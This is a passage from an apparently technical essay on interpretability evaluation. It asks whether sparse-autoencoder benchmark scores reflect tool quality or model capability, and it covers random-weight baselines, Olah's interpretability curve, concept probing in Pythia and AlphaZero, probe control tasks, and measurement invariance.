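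The layers in between complicate this, because they mix information from different positions and transform it. Heap and colleagues give a simple argument for why much of the structure survives. If the input is a sum of a few feature vectors, *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is mostly zeros, then multiplying by a weight matrix gives

Wx = (WD)z

After a random linear transformation, the same few features are active, but their directions are new. Real layers aren't purely linear, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through a small random network with a ReLU step. In some tests, the outputs looked even sparser than the inputs, which suggests that random networks may create some of the sparse structure as well as preserve it. They leave open which effect matters more in Pythia.

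The control had trained layers but no stable word vectors, and its interpretability scores fell to chance. This is good evidence that the scores depend on word identity. Without stable word vectors, a probe on the control should also do little better than guessing.

A trained model's activations also encode word identity, so not all of its 94% accuracy is evidence that it has a concept of professions or topics. A weak model with a full-activation accuracy of 85% might be barely better than an untrained one, and a researcher would have to run the same probe on a model with random weights to find out.

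Sparse probing separates the two models better because it tests whether a single latent encodes the concept. Suppose "nursing" occurs in 40% of the biographies of nurses and 2% of the others. A perfect latent for that word would classify (0.40 + 0.98) / 2 = 69% of a balanced set correctly. Only the full-activation probe can add evidence from "patient", "surgery" and hundreds of other words. On the random model, sparse probing of the latents did about as badly as probing single entries of the residual stream, or worse. Professions are readable from a random network's full activations, but they aren't concentrated in single latents.

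### Why did the random model do better on TPP?

TPP was the exception, with higher scores on the random model. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing TPP across models because probes on the random model start with much lower accuracy. That caution is reasonable, but the lower starting accuracy doesn't explain the higher scores. As shown earlier, it leaves less room for accuracy to fall, which would favor the trained model.

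Something else must have raised the random model's score. Probes with little evidence may be easier to damage, because more texts lie close to the threshold. The low token entropy of random networks suggests another cause. If the dentist probe relies on words such as "dental" and "orthodontics", and the SAE has a latent for each word, deleting 20 latents could remove most of that probe's evidence but hardly change the attorney probe, which relies on other words. In a trained model, information about dentistry may also appear at neighboring tokens and in general medical latents. Deleting 20 latents would then remove less of the evidence and might also damage other probes.

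If this is right, the high TPP score is accurate in a narrow sense, because the random model does keep evidence for different professions in different latents, though those latents just represent words. Checking the token entropy of the deleted latents would test this. TPP is also noisy enough that part of the difference could be chance, although Karvonen and colleagues trained several SAEs on each model. Either way, a weak model's high TPP score is poor evidence that it has learned anything about professions.

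### Tasks that word identity can't solve

The first-letter task used for feature absorption is less prone to this problem because the researcher tests the probe on held-out words. In a network with random embeddings, the vector for "short" has no systematic relation to the vector for "sharp". A probe can memorize which training words start with S, but this won't help it classify new words. It can do well on those only if the network's training has given the vectors for words with the same first letter something in common.

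The profession task holds out biographies instead of words. "Patient" appears in both the training and the test biographies, so a probe can learn a weight for the word in training and use it on the test. Two full-activation accuracies of 84% can therefore mean very different things, depending on whether the test includes new words or only new texts.

Karvonen and colleagues didn't run the absorption metric on the random model, because the metric requires a probe that can identify the letters. They also excluded unlearning, because a random model can't answer the questions. These evaluations would at least fail visibly on an untrained model, because almost no words or questions would be left to score.

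Predicting moves in board games also requires more than recognizing tokens. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied language models trained to predict moves in written records of chess and Othello games. The chess model was trained from scratch on 16 million human games, without being given the rules. After training, it predicted a legal move 99.8% of the time, and a linear probe could read the state of the board from its activations. According to Heap and colleagues, SAEs on the trained models extracted meaningful structure considerably better than SAEs on models with random weights.

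Heap and colleagues think language differs from board games because its concepts tend to be rare in the same way that words are. "Serendipitous" appears in few texts, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. A simpler reason for the difference is that the state of a board depends on the order of the moves. In the opening 1. Nf3 Nf6 2. Ng1 Ng8, both players move a knight out and back, which returns the board to its starting position. The record still contains "Nf3" although f3 is empty, so a network that preserved only the tokens' identities would contain misleading evidence about that square.

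Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues in which automated interpretability scores did distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers. This fits Heap and colleagues' own finding that the gap in scores is wider in small models. It also means that the result for Pythia-6.9B doesn't apply to every model.

### Random tools on a trained model

Sparse probing distinguishes a trained model from a random one, but it may not distinguish a good SAE from a bad one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the studied model intact and randomized parts of the SAE. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a third version, they let the decoder's directions change but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

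These partly random SAEs almost matched fully trained ones on Gemma-2-2B. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on sparse probing, 0.87 compared with 0.90 on automated interpretability, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on RAVEL's edits of facts. However, the third version can still learn a good deal, because a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can also reach 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to that starting point. The frozen versions are stricter, but they also learn, since training adjusts the parts that aren't frozen.

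Replacing the trained model with a random one seems to affect sparse probing scores more than replacing half of the SAE with random numbers. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and SAEs, but it suggests that a low score may be better evidence of a weak model than of a poor SAE. Researchers usually read it the other way.

### How features form during training

A weak model has learned something, so it lies between the random and the fully trained model. Researchers can study such models by using checkpoints from training. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, from step 0 to step 143,000. They treated latents at successive checkpoints as the same feature if their activity on 20,000 token positions correlated at 0.5 or higher.

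The rate at which new features appeared fell about 40-fold within the first 1,000 steps, which is less than 1% of training. Stecher and colleagues identified 51 features in Pythia-160M that stayed stable over most of the later checkpoints, and 37 of them were present by step 1,000. The model's prediction loss at that step was still above 5 nats, roughly equivalent to choosing among 150 equally likely tokens. By the end of training it was about 2.9 nats, equivalent to choosing among about 18. Some features therefore form well before the model becomes good at predicting text.

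About a third of the lasting features were already weakly active at step 0. Stecher and colleagues conclude that early training partly amplifies structure in the random weights. Word identity could account for some of that structure, since many of the lasting features respond to specific tokens, such as the symbol that replaces unreadable characters. In a barely trained model, a latent that matches one of these features may not reflect any learning.

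The features that were easiest to describe mattered less to the model's loss. Deleting the 32 lasting features with fairly confident descriptions changed the loss by 0.001 nats. Deleting the other 19, mostly character fragments and separators, raised it by 0.91 nats, although the 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 2.55. The SAEs had little training, with 4,000 steps and batches of 64, compared with 500 million tokens for the main SAEs in SAEBench. A feature might therefore look new at one checkpoint because a poorly trained SAE missed it at the previous one.

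The features' directions took much longer to settle than their patterns of activity. At step 1,000, a lasting feature was already active on many of the same tokens as at the end, but its decoder direction was almost unrelated to the final one. If someone tracks a concept-level score through training with a tool fitted to the finished model, the tool could fail on an early checkpoint because the directions differ, even if the concept is already there.

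*Learning to Read Out* (2026) found a similar problem in the output weights of Pythia-160M, which turn the last layer's activations into predictions. An SAE fitted to the final weights failed to reconstruct early ones. Separate SAEs for each checkpoint could, but they needed many more active latents, and the numbering of latents differed between SAEs, so a researcher couldn't follow one latent through training. Labels may also go out of date. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) followed a model that matches images with text and found that some features came to represent completely different concepts between 1% and 100% of training.

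A crosscoder avoids the numbering problem by learning one set of latents for several checkpoints, with separate decoder directions for each. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-1B and two other models of about the same size. At each checkpoint, they used sentences that test grammar, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject, to measure both the models' performance and the activity of the latents. A study of professions would need to pair a behavioral test with a search for latents in a similar way to show whether a weak model lacks the concept or has it in a form that the tool misses.

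## Do models represent human concepts more clearly as they grow more capable?

Karvonen and colleagues' explanation for the results on Pythia-160M depends on the premise that weaker models generally represent human concepts less clearly. This is plausible, but few experiments test it directly. Many related experiments instead measure whether people find a model's units easy to understand, which isn't quite the same as whether the model has a concept that a researcher chose in advance.

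### Olah's curve

The best-known version of the premise is a graph by Chris Olah, which Evan Hubinger described in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). It plots how easily people can interpret a model against the model's strength. The curve starts high because people can understand a simple model, such as a linear regression, by reading its coefficients. It then drops for stronger models. Olah's theory was that these models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused approximations. The curve rises again as models approach human performance and their concepts become crisper. Past that point, he expected the curve to fall because concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

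If this is right, Pythia-160M might be in the valley, with a mixture of clues (perhaps hospital words, female pronouns and the word "care") instead of a concept of nurses. A probe using these clues could still identify many nurses, but it would also label some hospital patients as nurses.

Olah has since asked people not to take the graph too seriously. He made it for a talk in about 2017 to convey a vague intuition, based on informal observations of image models. A classifier of handwritten digits with no hidden layer is easy to understand, while one with a single hidden layer is very hard. Large convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, are perhaps slightly easier when trained on digits or tiny photographs. AlexNet, a well-known classifier of ordinary photographs, has quite a few interpretable units, and its successor InceptionV1 has more.

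Olah now lists several possible reasons for this pattern, and suspects that a mix of them is at work. They would affect a concept-level metric differently:

| Possible cause | What happens in the weaker model | Likely effect on a concept-level metric |
|---|---|---|
| Modeling limits | Rough heuristics take the place of the concept | Even the full-activation probe does badly |
| Overfitting | Units respond to particular training examples | The probe does badly on new examples, and more training data would help |
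| Superposition | Several concepts share the same units | The full-activation probe does well, but single units do badly |
| Peculiarities of image models | Nothing that generalizes | None for language models |

In superposition, a model stores more concepts than it has units by letting concepts share units. Suppose one unit responds to cats and cars, and another responds to cats and trees. Neither unit alone identifies cats, but a linear probe that adds the two can, because only cats activate both. Olah thinks superposition is the main reason single units don't match single concepts in language models, whose features tend to be active less often than those of image models. Superposition may also interact with overfitting, since features that respond to only a few training examples are rarely active at the same time and can therefore share units easily.

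If superposition is the main cause, the valley matters less for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because researchers built them to separate overlapping concepts. A small model with uninterpretable units could still score well with a good SAE. But no SAE can help if the main cause is modeling limits.

Interpretability researcher Neel Nanda has objected that one-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones. A defender of the curve can reply that a one-layer model is simple enough to fall before the valley. But the defender then needs a way to tell simple models from confused ones that doesn't depend on how well people understand them. Otherwise any weak model can be called simple or confused according to whether people understand it, and no observation could refute the curve.

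Nanda's objection may not affect the premise about concepts. A one-layer model might do little more than record which words tend to follow which, so researchers could understand it completely and find no concept of nurses in it. A model can therefore be easy to interpret without having human concepts, and a concept-level metric depends only on whether it has them.

In a review of Hubinger's post, Daniel Filan doubted the evidence for the rising part of the curve. Better image classifiers seem to use concepts close to human ones, but he argued that researchers can't reason confidently about those concepts without knowing how the network constructs them. He noted that a wide enough search for images that strongly activate a unit turns up bizarre pictures, which suggests that people don't really know what the unit represents. He also argued that a system can have clear concepts that are hard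 to recover. Humans have concepts that other humans easily understand, yet neuroscientists struggle to identify those concepts from a brain's wiring and chemistry. A more capable model could therefore have clearer concepts and still score lower on a concept-level metric, if the tools can't recover them.

### Are better image models easier to interpret?

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used human participants to test whether models become easier to interpret as they grow more capable. The study covered nine image models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some pairs differed mainly in training data, such as a ResNet-50 trained on about a million images and a version trained on 400 million images with captions.

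For each model, they picked 84 units at random and asked crowd workers to predict what activates them:

1. The worker sees nine images that strongly activate the unit and nine that activate it least. These are either real photographs or synthetic images that an algorithm optimized for the purpose.
2. The worker then sees two new photographs, one that strongly activates the unit and one that doesn't.
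3. The worker picks the photograph that activates the unit more strongly.

The interpretability score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5. With real photographs as examples, all the models scored around 0.8, and most differences between them were not statistically significant. None of the newer models scored higher than GoogLeNet, the oldest in the comparison, and the most modern designs scored slightly lower. Accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate models were not easier to interpret, and with synthetic images they were if anything harder. Models whose classifications resembled those of humans were not easier to interpret either.

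Thirty workers judged each unit, which gives 2,520 answers per model for each type of example. At a score of 0.8, the standard error from random variation in the answers is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2520) ≈ 0.008. Differences between units add to this error, but a rise of ten points between small and large models would almost certainly have been visible.

However, the study provides little evidence about weak models. Zimmermann and colleagues started with GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, which is the most capable network among Olah's examples. Their result is hard to reconcile with a curve that keeps rising after InceptionV1, but they didn't test whether AlexNet or a digit classifier represents concepts less clearly.

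The experiment also tested only single units. If a model spreads a concept over several units, each would look hard to interpret, even if a probe could read the concept perfectly. The experiment also used no concept labels. A worker can do well on a unit that responds to a striped texture nobody has a word for. A unit for a named concept might respond to so many different-looking things that the worker fails. The study therefore measured whether a unit responds to one recognizable thing, and found no increase in this with model size or accuracy.

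Even the score of 0.8 overstates how well people understood the units. In the original task, one test photograph was among the most activating in the dataset and the other was among the least. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with slightly less extreme photographs, starting from the 99th percentile of the unit's activation. Scores fell sharply when the examples were real photographs and almost to chance when they were synthetic. Units that scored well in the original task didn't necessarily score well in the harder versions. A metric based only on a unit's strongest activations may therefore make several models seem equally clear when people understand little about how the units normally behave.

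Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, came closer to Olah's view. They replaced the human workers with a second model, such as CLIP, which turns images and texts into vectors so that similar meanings get similar vectors. For each unit, they collected the images that activate it most, cropped them to the relevant part, and computed a vector *v* for each crop. The unit's clarity is the average similarity between all pairs of different crops:

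clarity = average of cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all i ≠ j

They also measured polysemanticity, the degree to which a unit's images fall into groups with different meanings. These measures agreed fairly well with human judgments (correlations above 0.74).

Smaller and less accurate convolutional networks were usually less interpretable. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a narrow network such as ResNet18 has too few units for its concepts, so it must store several in each, which fits Olah's superposition hypothesis. But vision transformers, though more modern, were also usually less interpretable than convolutional networks. Dreyer and colleagues attribute this to the transformers' activation functions. Many transformers lack a ReLU step, so high activity in a unit is less closely tied to one pattern. A more capable model with a different architecture can therefore be harder to interpret.

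Their best evidence for an effect of capability comes from comparing ResNet50 and ResNet50v2, which have the same architecture. ResNet50v2 was trained more extensively and is more accurate, and its units were clearer. Both networks have the same number of units, so the difference can't come from extra room for concepts.

Clearer units may not be better for a concept-level metric, though. ResNet50 learned a mop-like concept and used it to recognize both mops and Komondors, dogs with white coats that look like mops, while ResNet50v2 learned a concept specific to the dog. The clarity measure is higher for the more specific concept. Suppose two crops of the same kind of object have a similarity of 0.9, and a dog and a mop have a similarity of 0.5. A unit whose 30 top images are all Komondors has a clarity of 0.9, but one with 15 Komondors and 15 mops has a clarity of 0.69. For a researcher looking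 for "mop-like texture", however, the weaker network would have the better unit. More training can make units clearer on average while a particular general concept becomes less concentrated.

A capable model can also lack concepts that a person would expect it to have. Dreyer and colleagues found no unit for Angus or Hereford cattle in ResNet50v2, although the network recognizes oxen and uses a unit for palm trees to do so. They looked only for single units, so a probe on the full layer might still distinguish the breeds.

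The disagreement between the two studies is smaller than it seems, because they measured different layers. Zimmermann and colleagues sampled units from many layers, while Dreyer and colleagues compared the layer just before the output, where units are likely to be most specific to one kind of object. Zimmermann and colleagues also found that later layers were easier to interpret than earlier ones in the two models trained on the 400 million captioned images. This trend was much weaker in the same architectures trained on less data. They conclude that large-scale training may make later layers easier to interpret and early ones harder. An average over layers could then stay flat while the last layers improve. This is another reason to be cautious about comparing Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B at one layer each.

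### Language models of different sizes

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models concentrate concepts in fewer neurons as they grow. They ran sparse probes for over 100 features of text on the neurons of seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, but the trend differed between features. Some features gained a dedicated neuron in larger models, some split into more specific features, and others hardly changed.

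This is the closest match to the premise behind SAEBench's explanation, since the models come from the same family as Pythia-160M. It supports the premise for the average feature, but not for any particular one. A larger model also has more neurons, so its best neuron for a label would be somewhat better by chance alone. Because Gurnee and colleagues probed neurons, part of the gain could also come from reduced superposition, and an SAE might have undone that superposition in the smaller models anyway.

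The steering results discussed earlier add little, because the scores of SAE latents were almost the same on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. More recent evidence comes from models that learned human concepts on purpose. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built a library of over 33,000 concepts, labeled their training text with it, and inserted a concept module between the transformer and its output layer. The module rewrites the activations at each position as a sum:

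h = k + u + ε

Here *k* combines the known concepts from the library, *u* combines concepts that the model learns without labels, and *ε* is the remainder. Each known concept *c* has a direction, K_c. The output layer is linear, so multiplying its weights *W* by K_c shows which tokens the concept makes more likely.

The Known Concept Alignment score measures how well the tokens with the highest values in W·K_c match the concept's label and description. A language model rates the match from 1 to 5. For "dentistry", the top tokens "dental", "teeth" and "orthodontist" should get a 5, while "blue", "seven" and "however" should get a 1. The final score is the average rating over a random sample of concepts.

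Madsen and colleagues trained two types of model with the module. One predicts the next token, and the other is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked tokens. For each type, they trained models of four to six sizes at each of four compute budgets. Larger models need more computation per token, so at a fixed budget they were trained on less text. This design makes it possible to separate the effect of size from that of training data.

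Alignment improved with computing power in both types, and most of the improvement came from data. They fitted the scores with this formula, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens:

alignment = e − (A_P / P^α + A_D / D^β)

The terms in brackets measure how far limited size and limited data keep the score below its best possible value, *e*. In the diffusion models, α is 0.022 and β is 0.346, so doubling the parameters shrinks the size term by 1.5% (2^−0.022 ≈ 0.985), while doubling the data shrinks the data term by 21%. In the next-token models, the size term is negligible and doubling the data shrinks the data term by 10%. At a fixed budget, a smaller model trained on more text had better-aligned concepts than a larger one trained on less.

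If ordinary models behave the same way, parameter count is a poor guide to how clearly a model represents concepts. Gemma-2-2B was trained on far more text than Pythia-160M, so a difference in their concepts could come from the text as easily as from the size. The Pythia models were all trained on the same text, so differences in alignment between them should be small.

But size mattered more for Concept Loss, which measures how accurately the module predicts which library concepts are present in a passage. Of the four measures, it is the closest to a test of readability. At a fixed budget, larger models did better on it. Larger models also separated known from unknown concepts better, according to a measure of the statistical dependence between *k* and *u*.

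Madsen and colleagues then compared predictions from the small models with measurements of Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters:

| Measure | Predicted from computing power | Predicted from size and data | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known Concept Alignment (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |
| Concept Contribution (0 to 1) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Concept Loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
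| Dependence between known and unknown concepts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |

The predictions for alignment are close but slightly too high. The predictions for dependence are wrong in opposite directions, so the small models are not a reliable guide to that measure. The accurate prediction for Concept Loss may be less impressive than it looks. If the loss averages over all 33,000 concepts and a passage contains ten of them, a predictor that gave every concept the same average frequency would have a loss of about 0.003.

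Concept Contribution, the share of the output scores that comes from *k* and *u* instead of *ε*, also rose with computing power. This doesn't by itself show that larger models use human concepts more, because the metric also counts the unknown concepts. A model that relied entirely on unlabeled concepts could score a perfect 1.0.

The main limitation is that Madsen and colleagues trained the concept module to detect the labeled concepts and to route predictions through them, so concentration and some degree of use are built in. Alignment is more informative because training didn't reward it directly, although it probably depends on the labels indirectly. The smallest models are also unusual. Because the library is the same for every model size, the concept module makes up about 89% of all parameters at the smallest size, compared with about 4% in Steerling-8B. The study shows that concepts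 can become clearer with scale when training encourages them, but not that SAEs would find professions more easily in a larger ordinary model.

### Human concepts in a superhuman chess program

At the upper end of Olah's curve, a model's concepts should become harder to recognize because they are better than human ones. Chess is a good test because programs have long played better than any human, and players have written down many of their concepts. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied AlphaZero, a program that learned entirely by playing against itself. It combines a neural network that evaluates positions and suggests moves with a search that uses the network to look ahead. AlphaZero is superhuman with the search, but McGrath and colleagues probed only the network.

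Some of the concepts McGrath and colleagues tested were simple, such as whether a player has both bishops. Others were scores from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose evaluation includes hand-written formulas for features like king safety and threats. The researchers ran about 100,000 positions from human games through AlphaZero at many points in its training, and fitted linear probes to the 16,384 activations of each of its 20 layers. They penalized large weights so that each probe used only a few activations. A good result therefore meant that the concept could be read from a layer's activations and was at least partly concentrated in a few of them.

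For concepts with a numerical value, they measured accuracy on new positions by the coefficient of determination:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Here *c* is the true value, ĉ is the probe's prediction, and c̄ is the average value. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. To check what the network added, they also fitted probes directly to its input, the board position.

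Most concepts became more readable as AlphaZero trained. Accuracy at predicting Stockfish's overall score was very low at first and began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps. By 64,000 steps it exceeded 0.75 in the middle of the network, and it leveled off around 128,000 steps. Many other concepts started to improve around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was changing rapidly. The network also learned to detect when the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move, and this concept became more readable from layer to layer. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it can't have learned these concepts by imitating people.

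But some concepts became harder to read. For Stockfish's score of material imbalance, which compares the two sides' pieces, accuracy in the later layers fell after about 100,000 training steps. In the trained network, accuracy for material and threats also peaked in the early layers and then dropped sharply. Training steps are only a stand-in for playing strength, but the decline during training is the opposite of what we would expect if better models always represented human concepts more clearly.

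McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses this information in early layers and then discards it or encodes it in a nonlinear form that their probes can't read. AlphaZero may also value pieces differently from Stockfish, as an earlier analysis of its games had suggested. The definition of the concept did matter, since a plain difference in piece counts, without Stockfish's adjustments for the position, became more readable in later layers. A researcher who tested only Stockfish's version in a late layer might wrongly conclude that AlphaZero no longer represented which side had more pieces.

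The probe's errors show how a human concept can fail to fit a strong model. McGrath and colleagues selected the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the prediction favored White much more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for such captures, because its search continues until an exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop mid-exchange, so its network needs to anticipate the result. The metric counts these predictions as errors even though they probably reflect something useful the network has learned.

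Some human concepts never became readable, and most of these involved pawns. The probes may be the cause. Boards usually have more pawns than other pieces, so a probe may need many activations to detect a concept about pawns, and the penalty discourages using many. Either way, a network that plays chess well can still score near zero on a concept that every chess student learns, so researchers can't assume that a capable model will pass a given test.

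McGrath and colleagues also predicted AlphaZero's assessment of each position from a set of human concepts. Early in training, material was the main predictor, and king safety and mobility became important only later. This suggests that AlphaZero began to use more sophisticated concepts as it improved, but the evidence is correlational because they didn't edit the activations to see whether its assessments changed.

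A probe for a human concept can't find a concept that humans lack. When someone asked Olah where the Go program AlphaGo Zero belonged on his curve, he said he could only speculate. He expected it to have abstractions that human players don't, but hoped that people could learn them with effort. Filan wrote in his review that, as far as he knew, studying the internals of Go programs had taught people nothing new about the game.

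*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) has since provided an example from chess, searching AlphaZero's activations for concepts without starting from human labels. The researchers kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI program, which showed that it was informative, and if a comparison of AlphaZero's games with human games suggested that it was new. They then gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated the concepts, to test whether humans could understand and apply them. These concepts may be among the clearest in the network, but a benchmark built from Stockfish's formulas would not count them towards AlphaZero's score.

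## How can a researcher check that a model is capable enough for an evaluation?

A generally capable model can still lack a particular concept, so a researcher has to check each concept separately, at the layer where the tool will read the activations. Most of the checks need only the labeled texts and a few linear classifiers, which take far less computing power than training an SAE:

1. Fit a full-activation probe for each concept.
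2. Compare its accuracy with that of a classifier that uses only the words, and with the same probe on a random-weights version of the model.
3. Edit the concept in the activations and see whether the model's output changes to match.
4. Run a supervised method on the tool's task, as an upper reference.
5. Report raw accuracies beside any normalized score.
6. Repeat the checks on the next smaller and next larger models in the same family.

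### What does a probe's accuracy prove?

A probe that does no better than guessing is a clear warning, but high accuracy is ambiguous because the probe may have learned the task by itself. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same kind of probe on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary had a random tag, so "dog" might get tag 7 wherever it occurred. ELMo can't have learned the random tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

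A linear probe on ELMo's first layer had a selectivity of 26.0 percentage points. A probe with a hidden layer was slightly more accurate on parts of speech (97.3% against 97.2%), but it also got 92.8% on the random tags, so its selectivity was 4.5 points. This is a good reason to use linear probes for step 1.

Control tasks also reveal a weakness in the random-weights baseline. The untrained network in this table received ELMo's trained word vectors as input, but its own weights were random:

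| Activations | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A part-of-speech probe on layer 2 is hardly more accurate than one on the untrained network. But words are harder to identify from layer 2, so the probe there must get more of its accuracy from something other than word identity. A tie with the random-weights baseline therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned nothing. Repeating the comparison with fewer training examples can help. Hewitt and Liang cite earlier work by Zhang and Bowman in which trained and untrained networks scored almost the same until the probes had less training data, when the trained networks did clearly better.

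*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the logic of control tasks. It tested a probe that scored about 74% on random tags, which made the probe look like the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that activations may still contain the information needed to predict random tags. If the activations identify each word, they contain what a probe needs to look up that word's tag. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and how well the activations preserve words.

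A control task also has to match the shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns random labels by position in a chain of reasoning, because position was the easiest thing for its probes to exploit. Shuffling the labels is a weaker test. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), which probed for ten emotions, a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 10.6%, about the same as guessing. That result helps rule out a mistake in the evaluation, but a probe trained on the real labels could still have relied on words. A classifier that used only the words scored 54.6%, compared with 63.6% for the best probe.

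### Is the probe only reading the words?

Individual words are the obvious shortcut for classifying professions. The usual words-only baseline is TF-IDF, which counts the words in each text and gives more weight to rare ones. How well it works depends on the concept. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a text with the concept above one without it. TF-IDF reached 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and attempts to bypass a model's safety training, which often involve distinctive words. For sentiment it reached only 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a method that used activations, because the meaning of phrases like "not bad" depends on how the words combine.

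This check is necessary for large models too. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that TF-IDF came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the probes on Gemma-3-12B's responses. A stricter baseline averages ready-made word vectors over the text, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did for one of their classifiers. These vectors carry some of each word's meaning, so the classifier can recognize a biography by a word it never saw in training, but they contain no information about context.

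The random-weights probe is still worth running, since it reached 84% on Pythia-1B compared with 94% for the trained model. It estimates how much information about the words remains at that layer, whereas TF-IDF uses the words directly. A weak model may score below TF-IDF even if it has learned something, because it may preserve the words poorly.

If the probe only ties with the words-only classifier, the model may still have the concept, because the words may be enough to solve the task. The researcher can then use test texts with misleading words, such as biographies of surgeons' patients or of nurses who mostly write about their hobbies. *Structured but Silent* (2026) ran a similar test of probes for the capabilities that a user's request requires. On 220 requests with misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right about 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for two classifiers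 that used only the text.

### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Even a probe that passes these tests may have found a related concept instead of the intended one. For example, a direction that identifies nurses might represent hospitals, which a test with doctors and hospital administrators would reveal. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) distinguish the question of whether a probe has found the right concept from whether it can read the concept, whether the concept's representation has a particular shape, and whether the model's output depends on that shape.

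A researcher can test whether the output depends on the concept by editing the activations. For example, they can compute a direction for nurses with DiffMean, as in AxBench, and add it to the activations while the model processes a neutral biography followed by "Her profession is". If the model represents nurses in this direction and uses it, the probability of "nurse" should rise much more than with a random direction of the same length.

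If an edit to the model's activations has no effect, it may have used the wrong direction. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes two different sets of directions that classified a model's medical errors about equally well (51.2% and 51.5%, with three classes), so accuracy alone doesn't identify the direction to edit. Asking the model directly isn't conclusive either. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which looked for environmental, social and governance topics, a linear probe beat the model's own answers in all twelve comparisons.

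A failure at this step is a reason to avoid RAVEL and steering for that concept, but the researcher can still use sparse probing.

### Can any tool do the task?

A supervised method, which learns from the labels directly, shows whether success is possible. Karvonen and colleagues trained one for RAVEL, the test that swaps facts about cities and Nobel laureates, and it scored 0.87. This makes an SAE's score easier to interpret. If leaving the model unedited would score about 0.50, the SAE that scored 0.706 in Chanin's audit achieved a little over half of the improvement that the supervised method did:

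(0.706 − 0.50) / (0.87 − 0.50) ≈ 0.56

If the supervised method had also scored about 0.50, we could conclude little about the SAE from its poor result. But the supervised method might fail because of how it was trained. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs for ten passes through the data, compared with two for choosing the SAE latents, and judged by inspection when it had finished learning. A better method might exceed 0.87, so the supervised score is a lower bound on what is possible.

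As with SCR, a small denominator would make this fraction mostly noise, so step 5 asks for the raw scores as well.

### Ranking tools and comparing models

These checks show whether a score is usable on one model. Comparing scores between models also requires what psychologists call measurement invariance. A test has it if people with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. An English vocabulary test might rank verbal ability fairly among native speakers and among learners of English, but it lacks invariance across the two groups because a learner who gets the same score as a native speaker probably has greater verbal ability.

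Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, apply this idea to language models. They write the score on one item of a test as

X = α + λξ + ε

where ξ is the trait, λ is how strongly the score responds to it, α is a constant and ε is noise. If α or λ differs between groups, equal scores don't mean equal traits. A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only λ to be the same.

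In SAEBench, the SAEs take the place of the people, their quality is the trait, and the studied models are the groups. Let *q* be the share of the possible improvement that a tool achieves. Two invented examples from earlier sections then become:

| Metric | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (full-activation accuracy of 0.95 and 0.70) | 0.65 + 0.30*q* | 0.65 + 0.05*q* |
| RAVEL (500 and 300 known entities out of 500) | 0.50 + 0.50*q* | 0.30 + 0.30*q* |

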